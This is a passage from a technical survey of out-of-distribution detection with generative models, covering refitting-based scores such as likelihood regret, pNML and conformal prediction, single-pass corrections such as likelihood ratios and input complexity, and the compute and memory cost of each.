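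The search adds error. Lüer, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores*, point out that the problem is non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a poor match when a better one exists. Starting from several random vectors helps only slightly, and a single search already takes several seconds. Salehi and colleagues describe successors that train an encoder to replace the search. *Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks for Multivariate Time Series* (2018) extends the method beyond images, running a similar latent search on sensor readings and combining the remaining error with the discriminator's output.

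AnoGAN's search closely resembles the latent variant of likelihood regret, but the two scores use opposite ends of the result. Suppose that both methods started from an encoder's output and that we measured the fitting error before and after the search. These numbers are invented:

| Input | Error before | Error after | Score from the remaining error | Score from the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
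| Outlier the generator can match | 100 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Outlier the generator cannot match | 100 | 95 | 95 | 5 |

The remaining error misses the outlier that the generator can match, while the gain barely detects the one that it can't. The VAEs of Xiao and colleagues reproduced house numbers with little visible loss, so the gain looks like the better choice for those models. I would expect the remaining error to do better with a generator that can only produce healthy retinas. The same search produces both numbers, so a detector could record both.

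### Moving the input towards the normal data

An autoencoder's reconstruction is a poor guide to where a defect lies, because the reconstruction is blurry everywhere and a small local defect can spoil all of it. Dehaene, Frigo and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative energy-based projection on a normal data manifold for anomaly localization*, show a VAE trained on images of a regular grid that returns a distorted grid when one spot is damaged. Their remedy is to leave the model alone and edit the image. Starting from the input x₀, they take gradient steps on the pixels to minimise

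E(x) = L(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖₁

L(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction loss, which is low for images like the training data. The second term sums the absolute changes to the pixels, which favours changing few of them. Dehaene and colleagues also scale each pixel's step by its squared reconstruction error, so that pixels the autoencoder already reproduces well hardly change. In their experiments, the descent stops when the loss falls below the lowest loss of any training image, so the number of steps varies between inputs. The score maps how much each part of the image differs from the edited version.

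They tested this on MVTec, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial object and texture, some with defects. AUROC here measures how often a defective pixel scores higher than a sound one, so it isn't comparable with the figures for whole images. Across the 60 combinations of four types of autoencoder and 15 categories, the edit improved AUROC by a mean of 9.52% and a median of 4.33%, but made it worse in 5. For the plain VAE, the large gains came mostly from textures it had handled badly. Its average AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.82 on the five textures, but only from 0.90 to 0.93 on the ten objects. The repeated steps seem to matter, since scores built from a single gradient of the same VAE were less accurate in every category.

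Dehaene and colleagues compare their procedure to making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to change a classifier's decision. Adversarial changes are often too small to see, so the descent could likewise reach its loss threshold without removing the defect, which would then get a low score. Judging by the experiments, this doesn't usually happen on MVTec.

Brain imaging researchers use a similar method, which they call restoration. Chen, You and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Lesion Detection via Image Restoration with a Normative Prior*, treat a scan Y as a healthy image X plus a lesion, and look for the X that maximises

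ELBO(X) − λ · TV(X − Y)

The ELBO comes from a VAE trained on scans of 600 healthy people. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises scattered edits more than a single solid patch. The search starts at X = Y and runs for 500 steps. Each pixel's score is the absolute difference between X and Y at the end. Healthy scans also change a little, partly because the ELBO is only an approximation. Chen and colleagues therefore choose λ to keep the change small on a separate set of healthy scans, so they need no examples of lesions.

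On scans of 285 patients with brain tumours, restoration reached a pixel-level AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83, depending on the model that supplied the ELBO. Two VAEs that used ordinary reconstruction reached 0.67 and 0.69, and AnoGAN reached 0.65. On scans of 220 stroke patients, restoration reached 0.77 to 0.79, and no baseline exceeded 0.66. *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020), a separate comparison, found a much smaller benefit, with an AUROC of 0.839 for restoration and 0.827 for a plain VAE, and almost identical mean Dice scores. A version of AnoGAN that replaces the search with an encoder beat both, at 0.856. Restoration's advantage therefore depends heavily on how good the baseline is. All of these methods are far less accurate than supervised ones. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, restoration had a Dice score of at most 0.45 on the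 tumour scans, whereas a network trained on labelled tumours reached 0.85.

Moving the input is better suited to finding a local defect in an otherwise normal image than to detecting an image from another dataset. The input moves along the gradient of the reconstruction loss or the ELBO, so the method tends to miss the same images that those scores miss. If a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 already reconstructs a house number well and assigns it a high ELBO, the optimiser will probably change it little. Neither Dehaene and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report tests on such pairs of datasets.

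### Refitting the encoder before likelihood regret

Researchers were already refitting VAE encodings for individual inputs before 2020, usually to approximate the posterior better. In semi-amortised inference, the encoder supplies a starting point for each input, and a few gradient steps then improve it. Kim and Pavlovic (2020), in *Recursive Inference for Variational Autoencoders*, warn that the results are often very sensitive to the size and number of those steps. This sensitivity matters more for an outlier score such as likelihood regret, because the score measures the improvement itself.

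The usual reason for refitting is that encoders generalise worse than decoders. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) cites several studies that found the encoder more prone to overfitting, so it produces poor latent distributions for unseen data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that a single trained encoder produces "confidently wrong posterior inferences" for outliers.

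In *Refit your encoder when new data comes by* (2018), Pierre-Alexandre Mattei and Jes Frellsen concluded that a VAE's encoder should be refitted to new data. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) follows their argument with VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, refitting the encoder on handwritten digits at test time. Before the refit, the decoder reconstructed the digits as images that looked like the training data. The paper also proposes a VAE whose decoder learns where its output should be uncertain. In that VAE, the refit moved the digits' encodings out of the region that clothing occupies, and the decoder no longer produced plausible images from them. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, usually saw no visible change after refitting. The effect of a refit on an outlier evidently depends on how the decoder behaves away from the training data.

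A better likelihood estimate does not by itself make a better detector. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, refitting usually raises the bound more for house numbers than for the photographs, so the refitted bound alone would score these outliers even higher relative to the photographs than the original bound does. Xiao and colleagues' contribution was to subtract the original bound from the refitted one.

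Likelihood regret needs an encoder to supply the original bound that it subtracts. In *Brain-like variational inference*, Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024) use no encoder and infer each input's latent variables by repeated updates. They report that this generalises better to OOD inputs than combining an encoder with such updates. Likelihood regret has no direct equivalent in a model like theirs, because the model already optimises each encoding for its input.

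### Refitting a classifier once for each label

Predictive normalised maximum likelihood (pNML) applies the idea to classifiers. Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *Deep pNML*, adapted it to deep networks. It asks how well the classifier could fit each possible label of the test input x if that label were part of the training data:

1. Add x to the training set with the first candidate label.
2. Continue training the classifier on the enlarged set.
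3. Record the probability that the refitted classifier gives to that label for x.
4. Go back to the original classifier and repeat with the next label.

Write p(y) for the probability recorded for label y. These probabilities come from different classifiers and generally add up to more than 1. Dividing by their sum gives a valid prediction, and the logarithm of the sum is the outlier score:

q(y) = p(y) / C, with C = Σ p(y) over all labels

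Γ(x) = log C

Bibas and colleagues call Γ the regret. It compares q with a "genie", an imaginary learner that knows the true label but must use the same kind of classifier. If the true label is y, the genie's advantage in log-probability is log p(y) − log q(y), which equals log C for every y. No prediction other than q gives the genie a smaller worst-case advantage.

With exact refitting, Γ lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of labels. It can't be negative, because adding x with label y never lowers the fitted probability of y, and the original classifier's probabilities already add up to 1. It reaches its maximum when refitting the classifier to each label in turn gives that label probability 1.

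Take a classifier with two labels, cat and dog, that gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for two different pictures. The figures are again invented:

| | Clear photograph of a cat | Unfamiliar picture |
|---|---|---|
| p(cat), after refitting with "cat" | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| p(dog), after refitting with "dog" | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| C | 1.05 | 1.85 |
| Γ, in nats | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| q(cat) | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The training data contain many cats like the one in the photograph, so refitting barely raises the probability of "dog", because that label would conflict with them. For the unfamiliar picture, the classifier can fit either label because the training data don't determine which is right. Γ therefore comes close to its maximum of log 2 (0.69), and the confident prediction of "cat" falls to almost even odds.

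Likelihood regret and Γ both use hindsight, but they measure different things. Likelihood regret fits the input itself, needs no labels and has no upper limit. It is high when the encoder handles x poorly, whereas Γ is high when the training data leave the label of x uncertain, even if the network processes x well. To prevent overfitting, likelihood regret relies on the fixed decoder and does not use the training data at test time. pNML instead keeps the whole training set in the objective, so that a change made to fit x must not worsen the fit to the training data.

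For CIFAR-10, Bibas and colleagues refitted the last block and the last layer of an 18-layer network for 10 epochs, or passes through the training data. Repeating this for each of the ten labels took 100 epochs per test image, half as many as the original training. Γ separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN much better than a score based on the ratio of two class probabilities (the KL divergence between the distributions of scores was 2.95, against 0.70). For random noise, the divergence was 3.58 with Γ and 0.79 with the largest class probability. These divergences do not convert to an AUROC, so they can't be compared with the results for likelihood regret.

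Γ also rises for familiar but difficult images. Among the CIFAR-10 test images, those that the classifier got wrong typically had higher regret, and the 70% with the lowest regret had an accuracy of 99%. Γ is therefore a useful measure of confidence, but a detector based on it will also flag some ambiguous in-distribution images. Γ is also less useful for detection when the network memorises its training data. A classifier that can fit almost any label to almost any image has high regret even on in-distribution images, so outliers can't score much higher. When Bibas and colleagues trained a network without regularisation, its average regret on CIFAR-10 test images was 0.49, and it rose to 0.81 when each training label had a 20% chance of being random.

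Bibas, Feder and Hassner later derived a formula that replaces the refits when only the last layer is allowed to change (*Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes this version in its comparison.

### Full conformal prediction

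Adding the test point to the training data and refitting is an older idea in statistics. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s, and its original, "full" form refits the model for every test point. To test whether x is an outlier, full conformal prediction adds x to the n training examples, fits the model to all n + 1, and measures how badly each example fits. The p-value of x is the share of the n + 1 examples, including x, that fit at least as badly as x.

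Suppose the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the model is their mean, and the test value is 10. The mean of all five values is 4, and their distances from it are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 6. Only the test value is at least 6 away, so its p-value is 1/5. A test value of 3 would give a mean of 2.6 and a p-value of 1, since every value is at least as far from the mean as the test value.

Refitting the mean with the test value included treats all five values alike. A mean computed from the training values alone would tend to be closer to them than to the test value, because they helped determine it. If the examples are exchangeable (their order carries no information), an in-distribution input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking after the refit. The probability that its p-value is α or less is therefore at most α, for any model and any distribution. A detector that flags p-values of 0.01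 or less raises false alarms on at most 1% of in-distribution inputs on average. It needs at least 99 training examples to flag anything, because the smallest possible p-value with n training examples is 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee covers only false alarms. The detector's ability to catch outliers still depends on the measure of fit, and a likelihood that ranks house numbers above photographs would rank them just as badly here. Likelihood regret has no such guarantee on its own, but a user can obtain one by comparing each test input's regret with those of held-out in-distribution inputs. This "split" form of conformal prediction needs less computation and leaves the trained model unchanged.

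For classification, full conformal prediction follows nearly the same steps as pNML, refitting the model once for each candidate label. It then gives each label a p-value and treats x as an outlier if every label fits badly, whereas pNML gives x a high score if every label fits well. If a flexible network can fit an unfamiliar image to any label, the image would get a high score from pNML but could pass the conformal test.

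## How do the scores that need no refitting work?

Each single-pass score relies on an assumption about why outliers get high likelihoods, and it tends to fail when that assumption is wrong.

### The likelihood ratio

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on DNA from known bacteria to flag DNA from bacteria discovered later. The model's likelihood barely separated the two (AUROC 0.626) because it depended heavily on GC-content, the share of G and C letters in a sequence. Images have a similar problem. For PixelCNN++, an image model, trained on Fashion-MNIST, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of blank pixels in the image.

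Ren and colleagues therefore treat an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which they assume to be independent, so that log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S). They train a second, background model p₀ and compute

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

The background terms cancel if both models predict the background equally well. In an autoregressive model, the log-likelihood is a sum over pixels, so they cancel pixel by pixel. A low ratio suggests an OOD input.

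Suppose a blank pixel lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats under either model. A clothing pixel lowers it by 3 nats under the main model and 4 under the background model, and a pixel from a handwritten stroke lowers it by 4 under both, since neither model has learned strokes. With these invented figures, two images of 784 pixels would score as follows:

| | Clothing | Handwritten digit |
|---|---|---|
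| Blank pixels | 400 | 650 |
| Other pixels | 384 | 134 |
| log p(x), main model | −1,352 | −861 |
| log p₀(x), background model | −1,736 | −861 |
| Likelihood ratio | 384 | 0 |

The digit's likelihood is 491 nats higher than the clothing's, but its ratio is 384 nats lower. Ren and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiment, where the ratios clustered around 0 for digits and were mostly positive for clothing.

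The background model has the same architecture as the main one but is trained on noisy copies of the training data, in which each pixel or DNA letter is replaced by a random value with probability μ, the perturbation rate. The right amount of noise destroys shapes but preserves the overall statistics. With too little noise, the background model is almost the same as the main one, and with too much it learns nothing useful. An optional penalty on large weights, with strength λ, also keeps the background model from learning fine detail.

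Ren and colleagues chose μ for images by trying 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and keeping the value with the highest AUROC on a separate set of outliers. For Fashion-MNIST they used notMNIST letters as the outliers, and the best value was usually 0.3. For CIFAR-10 they used greyscale copies of its own images, and the best value was 0.1. They also tuned without real outliers, using Fashion-MNIST images with 2% of the pixels altered. This selected μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, and the AUROC on MNIST was 0.958.

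They conclude that the settings are easy to tune, but in the validation run they report, those same settings reached an AUROC of only 0.414 on notMNIST, compared with 0.798 for the best of the nine combinations. A background model that works for digits can therefore fail on letters.

On the test outliers, the ratio was far more accurate than the likelihood. Averaged over ten training runs, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

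The improvement in genomics was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. The training data came from ten genera of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test outliers came from 60 genera discovered after 2016. FPR80 fell from 0.661 to 0.474, so a threshold that caught 80% of the unfamiliar sequences still flagged almost half of the familiar ones. The ratio did little better than chance on the two genera most closely related to the training data (0.535 and 0.514). An ensemble of 20 classifiers, which needs labelled training data, reached 0.866 and 0.807 on those two but was less accurate overall (0.695).

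### Input complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* that the likelihood fails because simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. To test this, they made random noise simpler by averaging it over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and its likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily. They also compared the likelihood of images from 12 datasets with the size of each image after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96.

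Their score subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / d − L(x), where L(x) = compressed length in bits / d

A high S suggests an OOD input. The score can also be read as a likelihood ratio. Any lossless compressor implies a probability distribution in which an image that compresses to b bits has probability 2^(−b), so the compressor acts as a background model for images in general that needs no training. A generative model should assign much higher probability than a general-purpose compressor to images like its training data, and the margin should be smaller or absent on other images.

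The next example uses invented bit counts for three colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values each:

| | Textured photograph (in-distribution) | Smooth image (OOD) | Noise (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits under the model | 10,000 | 5,000 | 25,300 |
| Bits after compression | 13,500 | 6,000 | 24,700 |
| Difference | −3,500 | −1,000 | 600 |
| S, bits per dimension | −1.14 | −0.33 | 0.20 |

The likelihood alone would flag the noise but rank the smooth image as the least anomalous of the three, whereas S ranks both outliers above the photograph. Serrà and colleagues suggest several ways to set a threshold, including flagging any input with S above 0. That rule would miss the smooth image here, so a threshold based on the scores of in-distribution images would be safer.

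With FLIF, a modern image compressor, and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA. The AUROC on noise stayed at 1. CIFAR-100 remained difficult, at 0.736. A smaller Glow reached only 0.765 on SVHN.

Serrà and colleagues report little difference between compressors apart from a few isolated cases, but these include the two standard tests. For a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three at 0.974, and PNG was the worst at 0.787. A user who doesn't know what the outliers will look like has no reliable way to pick the best compressor.

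These tests used the models' training images as the in-distribution images, which makes the task easier. When Serrà and colleagues scored held-out CIFAR-10 images as if they were outliers, Glow separated them from the training images with an AUROC of 0.618 (ideally 0.5). Some of Glow's accuracy on real outliers may therefore come from having been trained on the comparison images. PixelCNN++ showed almost no such effect, with an AUROC of 0.514.

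The complexity correction can also make a working detector fail. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods. When Xiao and colleagues applied the correction to such a model, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.518, close to chance. CIFAR-10 images have higher negative log-likelihoods than SVHN images but also larger compressed sizes, so subtracting the compressed size removes most of the difference between the two datasets.

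### Why both corrections can fail on a VAE

Ren et al. and Serrà et al. tested their scores on models that predict individual pixels in detail. Xiao et al. later applied both scores to a VAE and found that each did worse than chance in some cases.

The likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.265 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's small latent vector, which smooths out the background detail that the two models are supposed to treat differently.

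A rough calculation shows how this could happen. A latent vector has no room to record hundreds of random pixel changes, so a VAE trained on damaged images may simply learn to reconstruct the clean ones. It would allow for the damage by spreading a little probability over all 256 values. If the main model gives a pixel probability p, the background model would then give it about (1 − μ)p + μ/256, and the pixel would add

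log p − log((1 − μ)p + μ/256)

to the ratio. This quantity depends only on p and rises with it, so the ratio mostly repeats what the likelihood already shows. Xiao and colleagues used μ = 0.2 for CIFAR-10. At the average pixel likelihoods of their VAE, read in nats, a CIFAR-10 pixel would add about 0.16 and an SVHN pixel about 0.19, so the house numbers would still look more familiar than the photographs. The calculation can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio did much better than the likelihood on MNIST digits (0.792 against 0.008).

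With the VAE, input complexity failed on noise, with an AUROC of 0.032 using PNG. The VAE's average negative log-likelihood was 4.12 for CIFAR-10 and 5.98 for noise, a gap of 1.86. The gap in compressed size was larger, so subtracting compressed size from the negative log-likelihood gave noise the lower score. For Glow and PixelCNN, the likelihood gaps were 5.33 and 6.60, large enough that noise still scored higher after the subtraction.

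Part of this failure may come from mixed units rather than from the VAE. The VAE's figures are probably in nats, and 1.86 nats is about 2.7 bits. Noise takes up at least 8 bits per dimension even after compression. With everything in bits, noise would score lower on average than CIFAR-10 only if the photographs compressed to less than about 5.3 bits per dimension. If the likelihoods stayed in nats while the compressed sizes were in bits, the threshold would be about 6.1 bits. Xiao and colleagues do not state whether they converted the units.

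### Comparing the layers of a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables, z₁ to z_L. The lowest layer, z₁, is closest to the pixels, and each layer above it sets the prior for the one below. Havtorn et al. (2021) argue in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* that the lower layers learn edges and textures common to most images, while the upper layers learn what the images show. When they trained one model on images of clothing and another on digits, the two models' features were strongly correlated in the lower layers and less so in the upper layers. A VAE can therefore reconstruct an outlier well from its lower layers even if its upper layers represent it badly.

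Their score measures how much the model relies on those lower layers:

1. Compute the ordinary ELBO, with every latent variable drawn from the encoder.
2. Compute a second bound, L^(>k). Draw only the upper layers from the encoder, and draw the k lowest layers from the prior that the upper layers imply.
3. Subtract the second bound from the first. A large difference suggests an OOD input.

For an in-distribution image, the upper layers predict the contents of the lower ones well, so the second bound is not much worse. When a model trained on clothing is given a digit, its upper layers tend to produce something that looks like clothing.

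As with likelihood regret, log p(x) cancels:

ELBO(x) − L^(>k)(x) = KL(q_k ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q ‖ p(z|x))

Here q is the encoder's distribution and q_k is the version with the k lowest layers drawn from the prior. Likelihood regret compares q with a better distribution, which it has to find by optimisation. Havtorn and colleagues instead compare q with q_k, which is deliberately worse and takes only a forward pass to compute.

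Likelihood regret shrinks towards zero when both of its likelihood estimates use more latent samples. Havtorn and colleagues instead use more samples only for the first bound in their score, which removes the second KL term and leaves the one they want. Using 250 samples raised their AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.964 to 0.984.

The choice of k matters a lot. The next table gives the average difference between the two bounds, in bits per dimension, calculated from the averages that Havtorn and colleagues report. The CIFAR-10 model is BIVA, a hierarchical VAE with ten layers.

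| Training data | Outliers | k | In-distribution | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1 | 5.28 | 4.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2 | 16.2 | 22.8 |

With k = 1, the CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a lower average score than photographs. With k = 2 the order is correct, and the AUROC is 0.891. A simpler four-layer model reached 0.811. Havtorn and colleagues chose the k with the highest AUROC for each set of outliers, which requires examples of those outliers. For practical use, they suggest computing the score for every k and flagging an input if any of the scores is unusual for in-distribution data. Checking several scores raises the chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to allow for that.

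They also expect the score to fail on outliers that differ from the training data only in low-level statistics, because it relies on differences in the upper layers.

### Changing the VAE's prior

A standard Gaussian prior has its highest density at the origin, so the KL term pulls the encodings of all inputs towards the same point. Floto, Kremer and Nica (2021), in *The Exponentially Tilted Gaussian Prior for Variational Autoencoders*, replace it with a prior whose density is highest on the surface of a sphere:

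ρ(z) ∝ exp(τ‖z‖ − ½‖z‖²) ∝ exp(−½(‖z‖ − τ)²)

The parameter τ sets the radius. Training encodings can spread out over the sphere, and an encoding much shorter or longer than usual suggests an OOD input. The score adds this discrepancy to the reconstruction error:

S(x) = ‖x − x̂‖ + ½(‖z‖ − r)²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and r is the encoding length that minimises the KL term. If r is 10, an encoding near the origin gets a penalty of about 50, whereas a standard Gaussian prior would give it the lowest penalty. An encoding of length 9 or 11 gets a penalty of 0.5.

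Floto and colleagues tested the tilted prior on VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST. It did worse than the standard prior when τ was small, partly because they fixed the encoder's variance at 1 to simplify the calculation. Accuracy improved quickly as τ increased and overtook that of the standard prior. The score could still miss an outlier that the VAE reconstructs well and encodes as a vector of typical length.

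### Looking for unusual statistics

An alternative is to check whether an input's likelihood is unusually high or low for the training data. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple version that scores each input by how far its log-likelihood is from the average. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.845. On CelebA it reached only 0.458, because the likelihoods of faces overlap too much with those of CIFAR-10 images.

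*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to several statistics at once. Its method, DoSE, computes statistics such as the likelihood for each training example and fits a simple density estimator to them. It flags any input whose combination of statistics is rare in the training data, so an input with an ordinary likelihood can still stand out on another statistic. DoSE works with any trained model and needs no labels or examples of outliers. The likelihood path method is similar but specific to VAEs, and fits the density estimator to the reconstruction error and the size of the encoder's mean and variance.

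Another score, WAIC, uses several independently trained models. It subtracts the variance of their log-likelihoods from the average, on the theory that the models will disagree more about outliers. The paper that introduced it reported an AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, using Glow, but Ren and colleagues measured 0.146 with five PixelCNN++ models.

### Recent work with flows

Several newer single-pass scores use normalising flows, such as Kim and Yoon's noise-adding method. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a continuous flow, which turns Gaussian noise into images by following a differential equation. Running the equation backwards turns an image into a noise vector. If the flow is perfect, the vectors from in-distribution images follow a standard Gaussian distribution, while those from outliers, as a group, do not. OOD detection then becomes a goodness-of-fit test, which checks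 whether a vector looks like a draw from that Gaussian.

A simple test of this kind would use the vector's squared length. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the squared length averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 78. A vector with a squared length of 2,000 would be almost 14 standard deviations too short, although its density would be higher than that of a typical draw. The test would catch some inputs that a likelihood threshold accepts. However, a single outlier can still map to an ordinary-looking vector, and no real flow fits its data perfectly.

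*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) computes likelihoods from image features instead of pixels. It extracts features from each image with ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, and trains a small flow on the features of in-distribution images. The flow's likelihood should therefore be less sensitive to blank backgrounds and smooth textures, but the method can't detect differences that the features leave out.

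### Training and forward passes

These methods differ in how much work they need before deployment and for each input. The figures below count one likelihood estimate as one pass, although a VAE needs more compute per estimate when it uses more latent samples.

| Score | What must be trained beforehand | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | A main model and a background model, plus extra background models for tuning | 2 passes |
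| Input complexity | One generative model | 1 pass and one run of a compressor |
| Hierarchical VAE ratio | One hierarchical VAE with L layers | L − 1 passes to cover all values of k |
| Tilted prior | One VAE, trained with the new prior | 1 pass |
| DoSE | Any generative model and a small density estimator | As many passes as the statistics require |
| WAIC | Several generative models, often five | 1 pass through each |
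| Goodness-of-fit test on a flow | One continuous flow | 1 inversion, which evaluates the network repeatedly |
| Flow on image features | A feature network and a small flow | 1 pass through each |

Inverting a continuous flow needs no gradient steps, but solving its differential equation can take many evaluations of a large network. The number of evaluations depends on the solver and the accuracy required.

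## What does refitting each input cost when millions must be screened?

With the settings that Xiao and colleagues published, refitting one input takes 250 to 300 times as much computation as a plain ELBO, assuming the encoder and decoder take equal computation to run. This hardly matters when checking a few hundred scans overnight, but it matters much more for a continuous stream, partly because the extra work is hard to do in parallel.

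### Counting passes

If one forward pass takes compute E through the encoder and D through the decoder, computing a plain ELBO with a single latent sample takes E + D.

A gradient step adds a backward pass, which works from the loss back towards the input. Each layer does two calculations in this pass, and each takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass. The first finds how the loss depends on the layer's input, and the previous layer's calculations use this result. The second finds how the loss depends on the layer's weights, and is unnecessary when those weights are fixed.

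In the encoder variant, the encoder does a forward pass and both backward calculations, which takes 3E of compute. The decoder's weights are fixed, so it needs no weight gradients and takes 2D. Each step therefore takes about 3E + 2D, and 100 steps take 300E + 200D. The latent variant runs only the decoder, so each step takes 2D and 300 steps take 600D.

The likelihood estimates before and after the refit take K decoder passes each. The first also takes an encoder pass, as does the second in the encoder variant. The totals are:

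encoder variant = 302E + (200 + 2K)D

latent variant = E + (600 + 2K)D

These formulas assume one latent sample per step and leave out Adam's own arithmetic. They also assume that the program skips the gradients for the decoder's weights, which are not needed. Computing them anyway raises the decoder's compute per step from 2D to 3D.

The latent variant adjusts only 200 numbers, but at these settings its refit takes less compute than the encoder variant's only if D is less than three-quarters of E. D can be much larger than that. For example, a decoder that gives a separate probability to each of the 256 levels of each colour value in a 32 × 32 image has to output 786,432 numbers. If D were four times E, the refit would take 1,100E of compute in the encoder variant and 2,400E in the latent variant.

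Xiao and colleagues do not state K in their paper. Floto and colleagues used 200 samples in their timing comparison and attribute that choice to Xiao and colleagues. The next table also uses 200 and counts each encoder or decoder pass as one unit. Each step of restoration, the brain-imaging method, takes 2E + 2D of compute because the weights of both networks stay fixed.

| Score | Gradient steps | Cost per input | Units if K = 200 |
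|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ELBO | 0 | E + D | 2 |
| Importance-weighted bound | 0 | E + KD | 201 |
| Likelihood ratio from two VAEs, K samples each | 0 | 2E + 2KD | 402 |
| Likelihood regret, encoder variant | 100 | 302E + (200 + 2K)D | 902 |
| Likelihood regret, latent variant | 300 | E + (600 + 2K)D | 1,001 |
| Restoration | 500 | 1,000E + 1,000D | 2,000 |

The relative compute needed for refitting depends on the baseline. The encoder variant takes 451 times as much compute as a plain ELBO, but only 4.5 times as much as an importance-weighted bound and 2.2 times as much as a likelihood ratio that uses the same number of samples. Experimenters who already draw 200 samples per image may therefore consider refitting a modest addition. Floto and colleagues don't use the importance-weighted bound in their score because it is slower and did not improve detection with their prior.

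Predictive normalised maximum likelihood needs far more computation. For each CIFAR-10 test image, it goes through the 50,000 training images 100 times, which takes 5 million forward passes, plus the backward passes for the layers that change.

### Why more hardware does not shorten the wait

Each Adam step starts from the result of the previous one, so the steps for a single input have to run in sequence. If a step takes 1 ms, 100 steps take 0.1 s. Adding devices increases the number of inputs scored per second but does not reduce this 0.1 s latency for each input.

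The K decoder passes of an importance-weighted bound are independent, so a device can run them in parallel. Refitting steps must run one after another. A bound with 200 samples and a refit with 100 steps may need similar amounts of arithmetic but have very different latencies. The latent variant of refitting takes 300 steps, but each is shorter because it leaves out the encoder.

Small networks use a fast processor inefficiently when they run one step at a time. Based on the layer sizes that Xiao and colleagues publish, passing one image through their CIFAR-10 encoder takes about 18 million multiplications and as many additions. The encoder's share of a full refit, 300E, is therefore about 11 billion operations, which a graphics processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second could do in about 1 ms. Even if a decoder pass took ten times as much computation as an encoder pass, the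 whole refit would need less than 10 ms of arithmetic.

Real refits take longer than this because every step consists of many small operations, and most of the processor's arithmetic units sit idle while it starts each one. The usual solution is to process many inputs as a batch, but that is difficult in the encoder variant.

### Batching and memory

A neural network normally applies one set of weights to every input in a batch, so the processor reads each weight from memory once and uses it for the whole batch. In the encoder variant, this works only for the first forward pass, because after one refitting step each input has its own encoder weights.

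Refitting one copy of the encoder to 256 images at once, by maximising the sum of their ELBOs, does not solve the problem, because each image's gain then depends on which others are in the batch. An outlier among 255 ordinary photographs would have little influence on the shared weights, so its score would probably fall.

Software can instead run 256 separate encoders side by side, if there is enough memory. For every weight, the optimiser stores the weight itself, its gradient and the two running averages that Adam keeps. Each of these takes 4 bytes at standard precision. For the CIFAR-10 encoder:

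1.48 million weights × 4 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 24 MB per input

A batch of 256 inputs therefore needs about 6 GB. Memory use grows quickly with model size, because doubling the channels roughly quadruples the weights in the middle layers. The largest model that Xiao and colleagues tested has four times the baseline channels and about 13.8 million encoder weights, so it needs about 220 MB per input and 56 GB for a batch of 256.

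The latent variant avoids the problem. Each input has its own mean and variance, but all inputs share the fixed decoder, so ordinary batching works. The gradient of the summed ELBO separates into one part per input, and Adam treats every number separately, so no input affects another's score. (This assumes that the decoder has no layers that normalise across the batch, or that they use fixed statistics.)

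| Memory for the quantities being optimised | Encoder variant | Latent variant |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers adjusted per input | 1.48 million | 200 |
| Storage per input | 24 MB | 3.2 kB |
| Storage for 256 inputs | 6 GB | 0.8 MB |

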